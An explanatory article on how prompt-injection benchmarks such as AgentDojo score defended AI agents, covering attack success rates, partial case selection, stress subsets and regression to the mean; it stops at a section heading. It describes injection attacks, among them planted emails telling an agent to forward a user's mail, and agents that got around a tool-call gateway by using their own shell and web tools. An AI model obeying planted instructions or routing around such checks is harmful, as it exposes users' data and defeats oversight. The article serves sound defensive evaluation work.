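# Testing defended AI agents on public prompt-injection benchmarks: partial runs and comparison with unprotected model APIs

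## How injection benchmarks score an agent

A prompt-injection benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how often an attacker can take over an AI agent by planting text where the agent will read it. Developers who build a defence for agents often test it on an external benchmark, one written by other people, and publish the share of attacks that still succeed. The meaning of that share depends on how the benchmark builds its tasks and counts the results.

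### An inbox with a planted instruction

An agent is a language model together with the software around it, which is called the harness. The model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open an inbox itself. When a user asks the agent to summarise the morning's email, the harness gives the model a list of tools, such as reading the inbox or sending a message. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the details. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes an answer for the user.

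*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) starts from the same loop and notes that researchers have not yet agreed on one definition of a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it as having four parts: the loop, the interface to the tools, the management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and controls such as limits and checks.

An indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads while working. For example, a stranger might send the user an email containing a line that asks any AI reading it to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. The attacker never talks to the assistant, and the user may never see the line. But the harness pastes the message into the same input as the user's request, and the model has no sure way to tell them apart. The attack succeeds if the model then writes a tool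 call that forwards the mail. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) prefers the term agent hijacking, and its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) treats the attack as the latest form of an old security problem, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Chatbots that search the web face these attacks too, but the stakes are higher with agents because, as Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a filter can still catch a harmful sentence after the model has written it, while a sent email can't be recalled.

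### What a defence can be

The simplest defences change the prompt. A developer can put markers around every tool result and tell the model not to follow instructions between them, or repeat the user's request after each result so that it stays recent in the model's context. Another option is to have a small classifier check each tool result and stop the run if it finds something that looks like an injection. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of defence on OpenAI's GPT-4o using *AgentDojo*, a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs.

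Training changes the model itself. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave untrusted data its own message type and fine-tuned a model on inputs with simulated injections. During training, a frozen copy of the original model scored each token of the response as if the injection were absent, so tokens that served the user's request scored high and tokens that served the attacker scored low.

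A policy outside the model, by contrast, checks what the agent tries to do, because the injection may well fool the model. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), for instance, the harness allows or blocks a proposed tool call based on factors such as where the instruction came from and whether the action serves the user's intent. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a related but much simpler defence, a tool filter that makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. An assistant asked to summarise an inbox therefore never has the tool for sending mail. The filter can't prevent attacks that need only the tools required for the user's own task, which was the case in 17% of their test cases.

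Peng and colleagues divide defences into two groups. Model-level defences change the model's weights. System-level defences leave the model unchanged and add something around it, so developers can also use them with commercial models whose weights they can't access. In either case, a benchmark run tests a defended agent stack, meaning a model, its harness and one or more defences as one system.

### How AgentDojo builds and checks a case

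AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has tools and dummy data, such as an inbox, a calendar or a cloud drive.

The user task is a plain-language request, such as asking how many appointments the user has on a given day. The attacker's goal, called an "injection task" in the benchmark, is also a plain-language request, such as sending a security code from the user's inbox to an outsider. Certain fields in the dummy data that an attacker could plausibly control, such as the body of an email or the text of a web page, contain placeholders. The benchmark stores a correct sequence of tool calls for every user task, uses it to identify which placeholders the agent will encounter if it does the task correctly, and inserts the attack text there.

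The attacker's goal and the wording of the attack are separate pieces of code, so a tester can run the same case with either a static attack, which is fixed in advance, or an adaptive one, which is revised in response to how the defended system behaves. The two can give very different results.

After a run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, using the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after. A second function checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Neither relies on the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its engineering guidance on evaluations, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Debenedetti and colleagues had another reason to use code instead of a second language model as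 judge, since an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

The checks are all-or-nothing. One goal in the travel suite requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and send an email with the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did only one of these, and the benchmark recorded an attack success rate of 0%. WASP, a benchmark for web agents mentioned in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), instead records partial progress separately from full success.

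### Three fractions

A case, then, is one user task paired with one attacker goal, and AgentDojo crosses every user task in a suite with every goal in that suite. Three measures come out of the runs:

- Benign utility = user tasks completed with no attack present ÷ user tasks run.
- Utility under attack = attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task ÷ attacked cases run.
- Attack success rate (ASR) = attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ attacked cases run.

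The table gives an invented example with five user tasks and two attacker goals, which makes ten cases.

| User task (all results invented) | No attack | Goal A: forward the user's mail | Goal B: delete a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox | done | done; attacker succeeds | done; attacker fails |
| Count Friday's appointments | done | done; attacker fails | done; attacker fails |
| Pay a bill | done | not done; attacker succeeds | done; attacker fails |
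| Book a table | done | not done; attacker succeeds | not done; attacker fails |
| Find an old contract | not done | not done; attacker fails | not done; attacker fails |

Benign utility is 4/5, or 80%. The agent finished the user's task in five of the ten attacked cases, so utility under attack is 50%. The attacker's goal was achieved in three, so ASR is 30%. ASR doesn't capture the harm in the case that pairs booking a table with goal B, where the attacker gained nothing but the injection still stopped the agent from finishing a task it could otherwise do.

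The inbox case with goal A raises another problem, because the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Under the AgentDojo paper's definition, a case counts towards utility under attack only if the agent solves the user's task "without any adversarial side effects", which would lower the invented figure to 4/10. Peng and colleagues don't apply that condition. They define the measure as success on the user's task under injection, and note that their measures are not mutually exclusive. In the Slack suite, their model had a utility under attack of 72.4% and an ASR of 67.6% before any defensive training. Those add up to 140%, so the agent must have completed both tasks in at least 40% of the cases. Subtracting utility under attack from 100% would give 27.6%, far below the actual ASR.

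ASR also needs to be read alongside utility, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of 0%. In the AgentDojo paper, Cohere's Command-R+ has one of the lowest ASRs, about 1%, but it completed only 25% of user tasks when there was no attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has redirected them. Defences can also lower ASR and utility together. The classifier that screened tool results reduced GPT-4o's ASR to 8%, but benign utility fell from 69% to 41% because false alarms aborted many harmless runs.

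Some benchmarks don't measure utility. *InjecAgent*, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. It assumes that the agent made the first tool call correctly and gives the model a tool result that already contains the injection. It measures ASR but not whether the agent completes the user's task, so a defence that stopped the agent from working altogether would get a perfect score.

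The denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) can vary. Some models produce output that the harness cannot parse. Zhan and colleagues exclude those runs from their headline ASR and also report an ASR over all runs. If the harness cannot parse half of a model's outputs, the headline ASR is twice the ASR over all runs.

### How many cases make up the whole benchmark

A developer who has run "all of AgentDojo" might mean several different things. The 2024 paper counts 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. In version 1.2.1, which Peng and colleagues used in August 2026, there are 949 pairs. All of the growth is in one suite:

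| Suite | Cases in the 2024 paper | Cases in version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 240 (40 × 6) | 560 (40 × 14) |
| Banking | 144 (16 × 9) | 144 |
| Travel | 140 (20 × 7) | 140 |
| Slack | 105 (21 × 5) | 105 |
| Total | 629 | 949 |

At least some of the new Workspace goals came from outside the original team. Staff at the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) wrote them for *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), a modified copy of the benchmark. These goals involve stealing user data in bulk and were later added to the original benchmark.

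Every case has equal weight in the overall ASR, so Workspace now makes up 59% of the score, up from 38%. In the SecOPD paper, attacks on the untrained model succeeded least often in Workspace. The ASR was 11.8% there, 39.6% in Banking, 42.1% in Travel and 67.6% in Slack, for an overall ASR of 26.7% across 949 cases. Weighting the same four rates by the 2024 case counts gives about 34%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the six old Workspace goals were as hard for the attacker as the eight new ones. Still, a difference of about seven points could arise with no change to the model, the attack or the defence.

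Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is another edition of the benchmark, ported to Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute. It stays at version 1.2.1, but its default run replaces Workspace with an enlarged suite of 42 user tasks and 15 goals, so pairing every task with every goal in its suite gives more than 1,000 cases across all suites. It also lists 20 Slack user tasks where the paper has 21. Inspect Evals compares its results with the benchmark's public leaderboard. Its ASR for GPT-4o is 31.4%, against 47.7% on the leaderboard, while the two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are close, at 8.5% and 7.3%. The GPT-4o gap may come from the port's separate harness, a difference in benchmark version (the leaderboard entry dates from June 2024), or both.

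AgentDojo's software package and its set of tasks have separate version numbers, so one number alone can mislead. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* show repairs to tasks and checkers over many package releases, including a fix to the Travel suite that came with a new benchmark version and later fixes to benchmark version 1.2. A reader would want both numbers to know which tests a developer had.

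A published ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases the developers ran and what they compared the result with. The choice of cases matters because, at the per-suite rates above, the same model would score very differently on a hundred Slack cases than on a hundred Workspace cases. The baseline matters because an ASR of 5% is impressive if the same model in the same harness scored 60% with the defence switched off, but much less so if it scored 6%. Some developers measure this matched baseline. Others compare their defended stack with an API baseline, which is the result of calling a model through its provider's API without the tested defences. In that case, the harness may differ as well as the defence.

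## Why evaluators run only part of a benchmark

AgentDojo lets a tester choose cases on the command line. In the example that Debenedetti and colleagues supply with the software, `-s workspace` selects one suite, and `-ut user_task_0 -ut user_task_1` selects two user tasks in it. Workspace has 14 attacker goals in version 1.2.1, so this selection covers 28 of the benchmark's 949 cases. Without these options, the same command runs every suite and task.

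### The number of runs multiplies

Testing one model with one defence against one static attack takes 949 attacked runs. But developers usually want to compare several models and defences, and to repeat the runs because agents don't behave the same way every time. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, for instance, tested ten defences on five models. Suppose a team took a panel of that size, added the undefended agent as an eleventh condition and ran all of AgentDojo three times:

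949 cases × 5 models × 11 conditions × 3 repeats = 156,585 agent runs

Measuring benign utility on the 97 user tasks would add another 16,005.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software without injections, gives a rough idea of the price. One pass over its 555 tasks cost an estimated $16.12 to $191.00 among the seven best models, or about 3 to 34 cents per task. At those rates, the 156,585 runs would cost between $4,500 and $54,000. AgentDojo's tasks may cost more or less, so this estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude. *SlackBench* (2026), which tests agents on collaborative software projects, puts a full run at under $1 to over $500, depending on the model's price and the harness's design.

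Adaptive attacks multiply the number of runs again, because the attacker tries many versions of the injection on each case. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a defence based on training the model, allows up to 800 tries per case, and each try is a complete agent run. Testing one model with one defence therefore takes up to 64,000 runs for the 80 cases in its adaptive test, and would take up to 759,200 for all 949 cases. The paper's main results used an expensive attacker model, and a successful attack on the defended agent cost $34.90 on average. Its released code uses cheaper models and covers the 80 cases for less than $200, even if every attack fails. At that rate, the whole benchmark would cost about $2,400, so cost is becoming a weaker reason for using a small sample.

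The size of a run depends on the number of attack templates, models, suites and repeats as well as the number of cases. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used only 130 cases but tried seven attack templates on each, which gives 910 trials per model and input channel, nearly as many as a full pass with one template. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) kept all four suites for each of 13 models, which gives 52 combinations of model and suite, each with its own cases to run. Other teams ran fewer models or repeats. Ma and colleagues ran only two of their five models on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because of cost, and *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that 3 of its 16 models ran only once for lack of compute.

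### Runs that don't finish

An agent can get stuck in a loop, making tool calls without reaching an answer. These runs use a lot of compute because the model processes a longer history at each step. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) leaves out AgentDojo's entire Travel suite because Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, looped so much in it. A time limit would have ended the loops, but the evaluators would then have had to decide how to count the unfinished runs.

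Model providers can also cut a test short by limiting how many requests a customer may send. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios taken from a collection of agent incidents, but rate limits stopped the Qwen3 Max run after four. The paper marks this result as partial. Otherwise, the model's 25% refusal rate (one scenario out of four) would look directly comparable with rates based on eight.

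### Defences and injections that fit only some cases

Someone has to write the rules for a defence that blocks forbidden actions, and those rules differ between a bank and a travel agency. Kodathala's defence is a gateway on a separate machine that checks the agent's tool calls, and it was tested only on AgentDojo's Banking suite. Its main rule there is that the agent can send money only to payees on a known list. That list can't be used to decide which Slack messages an agent may send, so each new suite would need new rules.

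Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each argument of a tool call came from, on AgentDojo with the policies CaMeL's developers had written. They left it out on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies for each suite. They note that AgentDyn's developers did run CaMeL there and recorded zero for benign utility, utility under attack and ASR with every model. Because CaMeL completed no tasks, leaving those suites out loses little evidence about security. But it hides the work needed to adopt CaMeL, since a company using it for a new application would have to write the policies itself.

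Some defences don't cover every tool. Kodathala's gateway can check only the calls that the harness sends through it. In trials with two agent programs that kept their own shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. A tester checking whether the gateway applies its rules correctly could reasonably leave out cases that depend on such tools. The resulting attack success rate would cover only the tools behind the gateway, though an attacker could still use the others.

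An injection planted in a file can't affect a user task that never opens the file. Ma and colleagues therefore wrote each injection for one goal and one location, and scored it only on user tasks that read that location.

A weak model may also be unable to carry out the attacker's goal. An evaluator can check this in AgentDojo by giving the agent the goal as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. Narisetty and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could achieve three of the six goals in the Workspace suite this way. Dropping the other three would remove cases in which the defence has almost nothing to prevent, but the set of cases would then depend on the model.

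### A small test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe Research, which builds its own security tools for agents. They tested Progent, another team's defence, in which a language model writes rules for the tools and arguments that a user's task requires. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules, and the language model can update them as tool results come in. Progent's developers had reported that it cut the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues wanted to know whether it would also work with a small open-weight model, and against an attack designed to defeat Progent.

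They ran Qwen2.5-7B on a single graphics processor, using it both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of Banking, Slack and Workspace with every attacker goal in the same suite, giving 160 cases. They tested these cases without a defence, with Progent under AgentDojo's static attack, and with Progent under their own adaptive attack. They repeated each condition three times, for a total of 1,440 attacked runs. They say they left out Travel because the loops required too much computation, but they don't explain why they used only eight user tasks per suite.

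| Suite | Cases | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent, static attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under static attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 72 | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 40 | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace | 48 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Mean of the suites | | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

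Banking is the best evidence for Progent, because ASR fell by a factor of ten while the agent completed as many user tasks as before. In Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before, so some attacks may have failed only because it was getting less done. Progent halved utility in Workspace, where no attacks had succeeded without it. Mean utility fell slightly further under the adaptive attack, to 25.8%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, which makes a full defended run far more expensive than an undefended one.

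A broken test could have produced the zero in Workspace, so Narisetty and colleagues read through a representative run. The injection had reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question about appointments. They suggest that a small model asked only to read and summarise is less likely to start taking actions. Attacks on these cases can succeed, though. SecPO's adaptive test includes what appear to be the same 48 Workspace cases, along with 32 cases from other suites. Its attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 72 of the 80 cases (90%), so even if it succeeded in all 32 of the others, it must have succeeded in at least 40 Workspace cases.

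Workspace has a large effect on the headline ASR, which is an unweighted mean of the three suites. Progent reduces that mean from 25.8% to 4.2%. Without Workspace, the mean would fall from about 39% to 6%, and counting each of the 160 cases equally gives a fall from about 23% to 3.5%. Progent cuts ASR about sixfold in all three calculations, so the weighting affects the absolute rates much more than the relative reduction.

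The adaptive result deserves less confidence because Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack by hand and didn't optimise it against the defended agent. ASR in Slack was lower under this attack than under the static one, probably because, as they suggest, wording meant to influence Progent's rules was less persuasive to the agent. An ASR of 2.6% is therefore weak evidence of what a more persistent attacker could do. The choice of Qwen2.5-7B to write the rules also matters, since Progent's developers used GPT-4o and a stronger model might write better rules or fail in different ways.

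Narisetty and colleagues list most of these limits themselves. They ran the same 160 cases in every condition, so the comparison is fair for those cases. The standard deviation of 0.3 points on the 4.2% figure measures how much the result changed when they reran the same cases, so it doesn't show whether the comparison holds for others. They argue that the three suites span the observed range of results, but they have no results for Travel.

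### What five papers ran

Researchers disagree about which suites are worth running. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) focuses on Banking, as Kodathala does. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues skipped Banking in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) because they considered it less realistic, and attacked 80 cases from the other three suites. The table covers the AgentDojo tests in five papers. The case counts for Ma and Narisetty are calculated from the numbers of tasks and goals.

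| Evaluation | Cases per condition | Suites | Stated reason for the selection | Can a reader reconstruct the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 80 | Slack, Travel, Workspace | Banking less realistic; none for the number 80 | No, the benchmark description has no task list |
| Ma and colleagues, June 2026 | 389 | Banking, Slack, Travel | Most Workspace cases completed neither task in a preliminary run | Yes, every case in three suites |
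| Narisetty and colleagues, June 2026 | 160 | Banking, Slack, Workspace | Loops in Travel; none for eight user tasks | Yes, first eight user tasks with all goals |
| Kodathala, July 2026 | 20 | Banking | None with the experiment | No, the experiment's description gives no rule |
| *SecPO*, October 2026, adaptive test | 80 | Slack, Travel, Workspace | None, though it reproduces the attack by Nasr and colleagues | Yes, exact task numbers, but no rule for choosing them |

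SecPO lists its 80 cases so that anyone can rerun them, but it doesn't explain why the Slack part uses user tasks 0, 2, 3, 7 and 12. Kodathala's paper doesn't directly describe its 20 cases, but one blocked payment lowered benign utility from 100% to 80%, which suggests that the test had only five user tasks. Test sizes also vary outside the table. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) reports 64 attacked cases and 32 benign ones.

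These differences make it hard to compare results across papers. *SecPO*'s overview chart shows an ASR of 11.3% for GPT-5.5 and 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from the 80 cases in the table, none of which are in Banking. The Claude figure comes from *Render Before Reading*, which used only Banking cases and a different attack budget. *SecPO* discloses this, but a reader looking only at the chart could easily miss that the two figures share no test cases.

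### Choosing before or after seeing results

A selection is result-blind if the tester makes it without using any outcome of the runs. Taking the first eight user tasks in each suite is result-blind, and so is stopping at 160 cases for budget reasons, provided the tester fixes the list beforehand. This keeps the tester from skewing the result by dropping cases with unwanted outcomes, but the sample may still be unrepresentative. For example, SecPO's Workspace cases use only goals 0 to 5, so they probably omit the eight newer goals about bulk data theft.

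A selection is result-dependent if outcomes influence which cases are kept. Ma and colleagues left out Workspace after a preliminary run in which 52.9% of its cases completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal. This sensibly avoided spending money on cases that couldn't distinguish between defences, but those cases were all failed attacks, so leaving them out probably raised the overall ASR. Narisetty and colleagues kept Workspace despite its ASR of zero, which lowered their overall ASR. Neither choice favours a particular defence as long as every condition uses the same cases. The danger is greater when developers test their own defence and can drop cases after seeing where it fails.

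A tester may drop looping cases only to limit cost, but can't know which cases loop without running the agent, and looping may be related to whether the attack succeeds. For example, an agent might finish 150 of 200 cases and loop in the other 50. If the attack succeeds in 15 of the finished cases, the reported attack success rate (ASR) is 10%. That figure could be too low or too high. If the agent also carried out the attacker's goal in 25 of the looping cases before getting stuck, ASR over all 200 would be 20%. If it did so in none of them, ASR would be 7.5%.

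The comparison is less reliable if only the defended agent gets stuck in loops and the tester drops those cases from the defended condition alone, because the two attack success rates (ASRs) then cover different cases. Dropping the same cases from both conditions fixes this, but the remaining sample still depends on how the defended agent behaved.

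## The case for testing where undefended attacks succeed

Some testers first attack an undefended agent, then deliberately test the defence only on the cases where those attacks succeeded. These cases form a stress subset. The argument for using one is that if the agent would have ignored an injection anyway, a useless defence gets the same result as a good one. For instance, no attack on the undefended agent succeeded in the 48 Workspace cases that Narisetty and colleagues ran, so those runs could show how much Progent reduced utility, but not whether it protected the agent.

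Easy cases, in which the agent resists without a defense, also waste runs. In an invented example, the attack succeeds 90% of the time in 10 of a benchmark's 100 cases, 30% of the time in another 30, and 2% of the time in the remaining 60. Running each case once gives 19.2 successes on average. The 60 easy cases take up 60% of the runs but account for only 1.2 of those successes. An adaptive attack wastes even more, because it uses all its allowed tries on every case it can't break.

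Easy cases also make defences look more alike. If one defence stops half of the attacks that would have succeeded and another stops 90%, their ASRs over the 100 invented cases are 9.6% and 1.9%, and a reader might call both low. The ASRs would be 50% and 10% in cases where the attack always succeeds without a defence.

A successful attack on the undefended agent also proves that the test case works, because the injection must have reached the model and the agent must have had the means to carry out the attacker's goal. And a real attacker who can choose a target has no reason to pick one at random.

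### INFUSE's defence test

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences in this way. Its benchmark has 40 tasks for command-line agents, such as fixing a bug or tidying a set of files, and 56 attacks that hide instructions in files, terminal output and other things the agent reads. A language model judges from the record of each run whether the attack changed what the agent did. Across 19 models without defences, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 19.6%.

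The defence test used five models, 20 of the attacks and up to 10 of the tasks, chosen for high undefended ASR. The mean ASR in this test was 58.2% without a defence. The table gives the means for the five defences. The figures for delimiters and paraphrasing are calculated from the reported reductions.

| Defence | How it works | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | Puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow nothing else, and repeats this after every tool result | 14.3% |
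| Delimiter isolation | Puts labelled markers around every tool result | 25.7% |
| Input transformation | Has the model paraphrase tool results as neutral facts before the agent reads them | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Separate classifier that blocks suspicious tool results | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | Separate classifier that blocks suspicious tool results | 44.0% |

The high starting point makes these differences easy to see. Hardening and delimiters are 11 points apart. If each defense cut ASR by the same proportion as it does here, but from a starting point of 19.6%, they would be only about 4 points apart.

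Nguyen and colleagues warn against extrapolating the absolute reductions to the full benchmark. Hardening lowered the ASR by 43.9 points, which is more than twice the ASR on the full benchmark. The defence test also differed in its models as well as its tasks. Its five models had a mean ASR of about 25% on the full benchmark, so they were more vulnerable than average. None of the 20 attacks came from the data exfiltration category, one of the benchmark's five types of threat, so the 14.3% is no evidence about whether hardening stops an agent from leaking passwords or keys.

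The choice of tasks isn't fully explained either. Nine of the ten have the highest ASRs in the per-task results, but the tenth, a bug fix with an ASR of 14.8%, ranks fifteenth. It may have ranked higher on the 20 attacks alone.

Coverage was also uneven. For four of the five models, the first three defences in the table ran on only the seven most vulnerable of the ten tasks. Those seven had a mean ASR of 43% in the per-task results, against 22% for the other three. Three of those four models apparently had a baseline covering all ten tasks, so their defended runs used harder cases than their undefended runs, which probably understates how much hardening and delimiters helped these models. The two classifiers seem to have run on all ten tasks, which would have made them look better by comparison, so the finding that hardening beat them seems sound. The result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is less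 certain. It showed the largest drop under hardening, 68.6 points, but its baseline covers only 70 of the 200 possible cases.

A stress subset is also bad at detecting defences that make an agent more vulnerable. In a separate test on 200 cases, Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent to shell commands and found that ASR for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, or from about 13 successful attacks to about 54. At least 40 of the successes therefore came in cases where the attack had failed without Progent. A tester who had kept only the 13 cases where it had succeeded would have missed all of them. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the rise, which may be specific to their adaptation, but a test for this kind of failure has to include cases where the attack fails against the undefended agent.

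Nguyen and colleagues don't say in the appendix whether they ran the undefended agent again after choosing the tasks. They describe one run for each combination of model, task and attack, so the 58.2% may come from the same runs they used to choose the tasks.

### What one screening run does to the baseline

Reusing the screening runs as the baseline can make a defence look better than it is, because an attack may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Let pᵢ be the chance that the attack succeeds in case i. The tester runs every case once and keeps the successes. Case i survives this screening with probability pᵢ, so the tester expects to keep Σpᵢ cases. Suppose the tester now runs the kept cases again without changing anything. The chance that case i survives the screening and then succeeds again is pᵢ × pᵢ. The expected ASR on the rerun is therefore:

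Σpᵢ² ÷ Σpᵢ

Strictly, this is a ratio of two averages, but a close approximation with many cases. The table applies it to the invented benchmark from the start of this section.

| Cases (invented) | Chance of success in each | Expected to survive screening | Expected to succeed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.024 |
| Total: 100 | | 19.2 | 10.824 |

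The ASR over all 100 cases is 19.2%. On the kept cases, it is 100% in the screening run, because the tester kept only successes, and 56.4% (10.824 ÷ 19.2) in the rerun. If a developer switched on a defence that does nothing before the rerun and used the screening run as the baseline, the defence would seem to have cut ASR from 100% to 56%.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when retested, because chance contributed to some of the first results. Here, nearly half of the kept cases come from the group in which the attack usually fails.

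Stricter screening reduces the problem. If the tester keeps only cases in which the attack succeeds twice in a row, the expected ASR on the next run is about 75%, but only about 11 cases are left. Looser screening makes the problem worse. If the tester makes five independent attempts at each case and keeps those with at least one success, about 41 cases are left, and the expected ASR on a single rerun is about 41%.

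The remedy is to do a new undefended run on the chosen cases after the list is final. Attacks would then succeed about 56% of the time both with the useless defence and without it. A defence that halved the attacker's chances in every case would lower the success rate to 28%, correctly showing a cut of one half. Compared with the screening run, the same result would have looked like a cut of 72%.

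A fresh baseline makes the comparison fair for the chosen cases, but the defence's effect may differ in size on other cases. For example, a defence might stop every attack except those in the 10 most vulnerable cases. On the stress subset, it would lower ASR from 56% to 42%, a cut of one quarter. Over the whole benchmark, it would lower ASR from 19.2% to 9%, a cut of more than half, so the stress subset would make the defence look worse than it is.

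In INFUSE, regression to the mean is probably small even if the baseline wasn't fresh. Nguyen and colleagues chose whole tasks and kept the failed attacks on them, which is why the baseline is 58.2% and not 100%. In the per-task results, each of the ten tasks has an ASR based on 551 to 742 undefended runs, so luck had little influence on which tasks looked vulnerable. Regression to the mean is a much greater risk when a tester picks individual cases after running each one once. It may also partly explain why only 22.4% of already compromised cases succeeded again when Nguyen and colleagues replayed them in other harnesses.

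Nguyen and colleagues also set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in word choice. If this made every run identical, each pᵢ would be either 0 or 1 and the formula would give 100%, with no regression. They caution that the output of models called through an API may still vary. Changing the attack or model can also lower the rate. If qᵢ is the chance of success under the new conditions, the expected ASR becomes Σpᵢqᵢ ÷ Σpᵢ, which can be low even when every screening result was repeatable.

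### PIPETTE's forty cases

PIPETTE is a training method that generates varied injections and teaches an agent to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with static attacks on 420 cases and two adaptive attacks on 40. They picked individual cases, and their results show how much changing the model can matter.

The smaller set was used to limit the number of agent runs. The two adaptive attacks, TAP and GENETIC, allow up to 250 and 248 tries per case, respectively. After each failure, an attacker model rewrites the injection using a judge model's score, which is based on what the agent did. Running both attacks on all 420 cases could take 209,160 agent runs for each version of each model, compared with 19,920 for 40 cases.

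He and colleagues chose the 40 cases from those that at least one static attack had broken on an undefended Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They took ten from each suite, preferring cases in which the agent had also completed the user's task. They sorted equally preferred cases by the attacker goal's number, then by the user task's number, and took the first ones.

This rule is easy to reproduce, but it selects a narrow set of cases. All ten Slack cases use the same one of the suite's five attacker goals, and seven of the ten Travel cases share another goal. A defence that happened to block those two goals would stop the attack in 17 of the 40 cases.

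He and colleagues then ran the adaptive attacks on three other models, with and without defences, using the same 40 cases each time. Meta-SecAlign is an earlier defence that, like SecOPD, trains the model.

| Model | Defence | ASR under TAP | ASR under GENETIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
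| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

A stress subset needs a fresh baseline, which the undefended rows provide. The subset works as intended for GPT-OSS-20B, where GENETIC broke 37 of the 40 cases without PIPETTE and 4 with it. A random set of 40 cases might have left less room for improvement.

However, the subset is a weak test for Llama-3.1-8B. Before any defensive training, the two adaptive attacks succeeded in only 3 and 7 of the 40 cases, even with hundreds of tries each. One of the static attacks had succeeded in 30.5% of the 420 cases on the same undefended model. The adaptive attacks may have been weaker against Llama because they started from a description of the attacker's goal and were written by a model with only 4 billion parameters. Whether a case is vulnerable therefore depends on both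 the attack and the model, and a tester who changes either one needs to check that the undefended agent still fails.

He and colleagues don't report a fresh undefended result under the adaptive attacks for Qwen3-4B, the model they used to choose the cases. They compare versions of it trained on attacks from two older tools. The highest ASR across three attacks was 47.5% for one version and 27.5% for the other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives these as 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and tells readers to treat them as a stress test on known weak spots. The two figures can be compared because they cover the same cases. But static attacks had broken all 40 cases during screening, so a reader who used 100% as the baseline would conclude that even the weaker version stopped about half of the attacks. Without a fresh undefended run, nobody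 can tell how much of that drop came from the training.

The selection also affected utility. Undefended GPT-OSS-20B completed the user's task in 87.5% of the 40 cases under TAP, but in only 50.5% of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with no attack present. The injections are unlikely to have improved the agent's performance, so He and colleagues probably favoured cases in which the user's task was easy to complete. They warn that utility under attack on this subset isn't comparable with utility over all 420 cases.

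### Attacks chosen on one model

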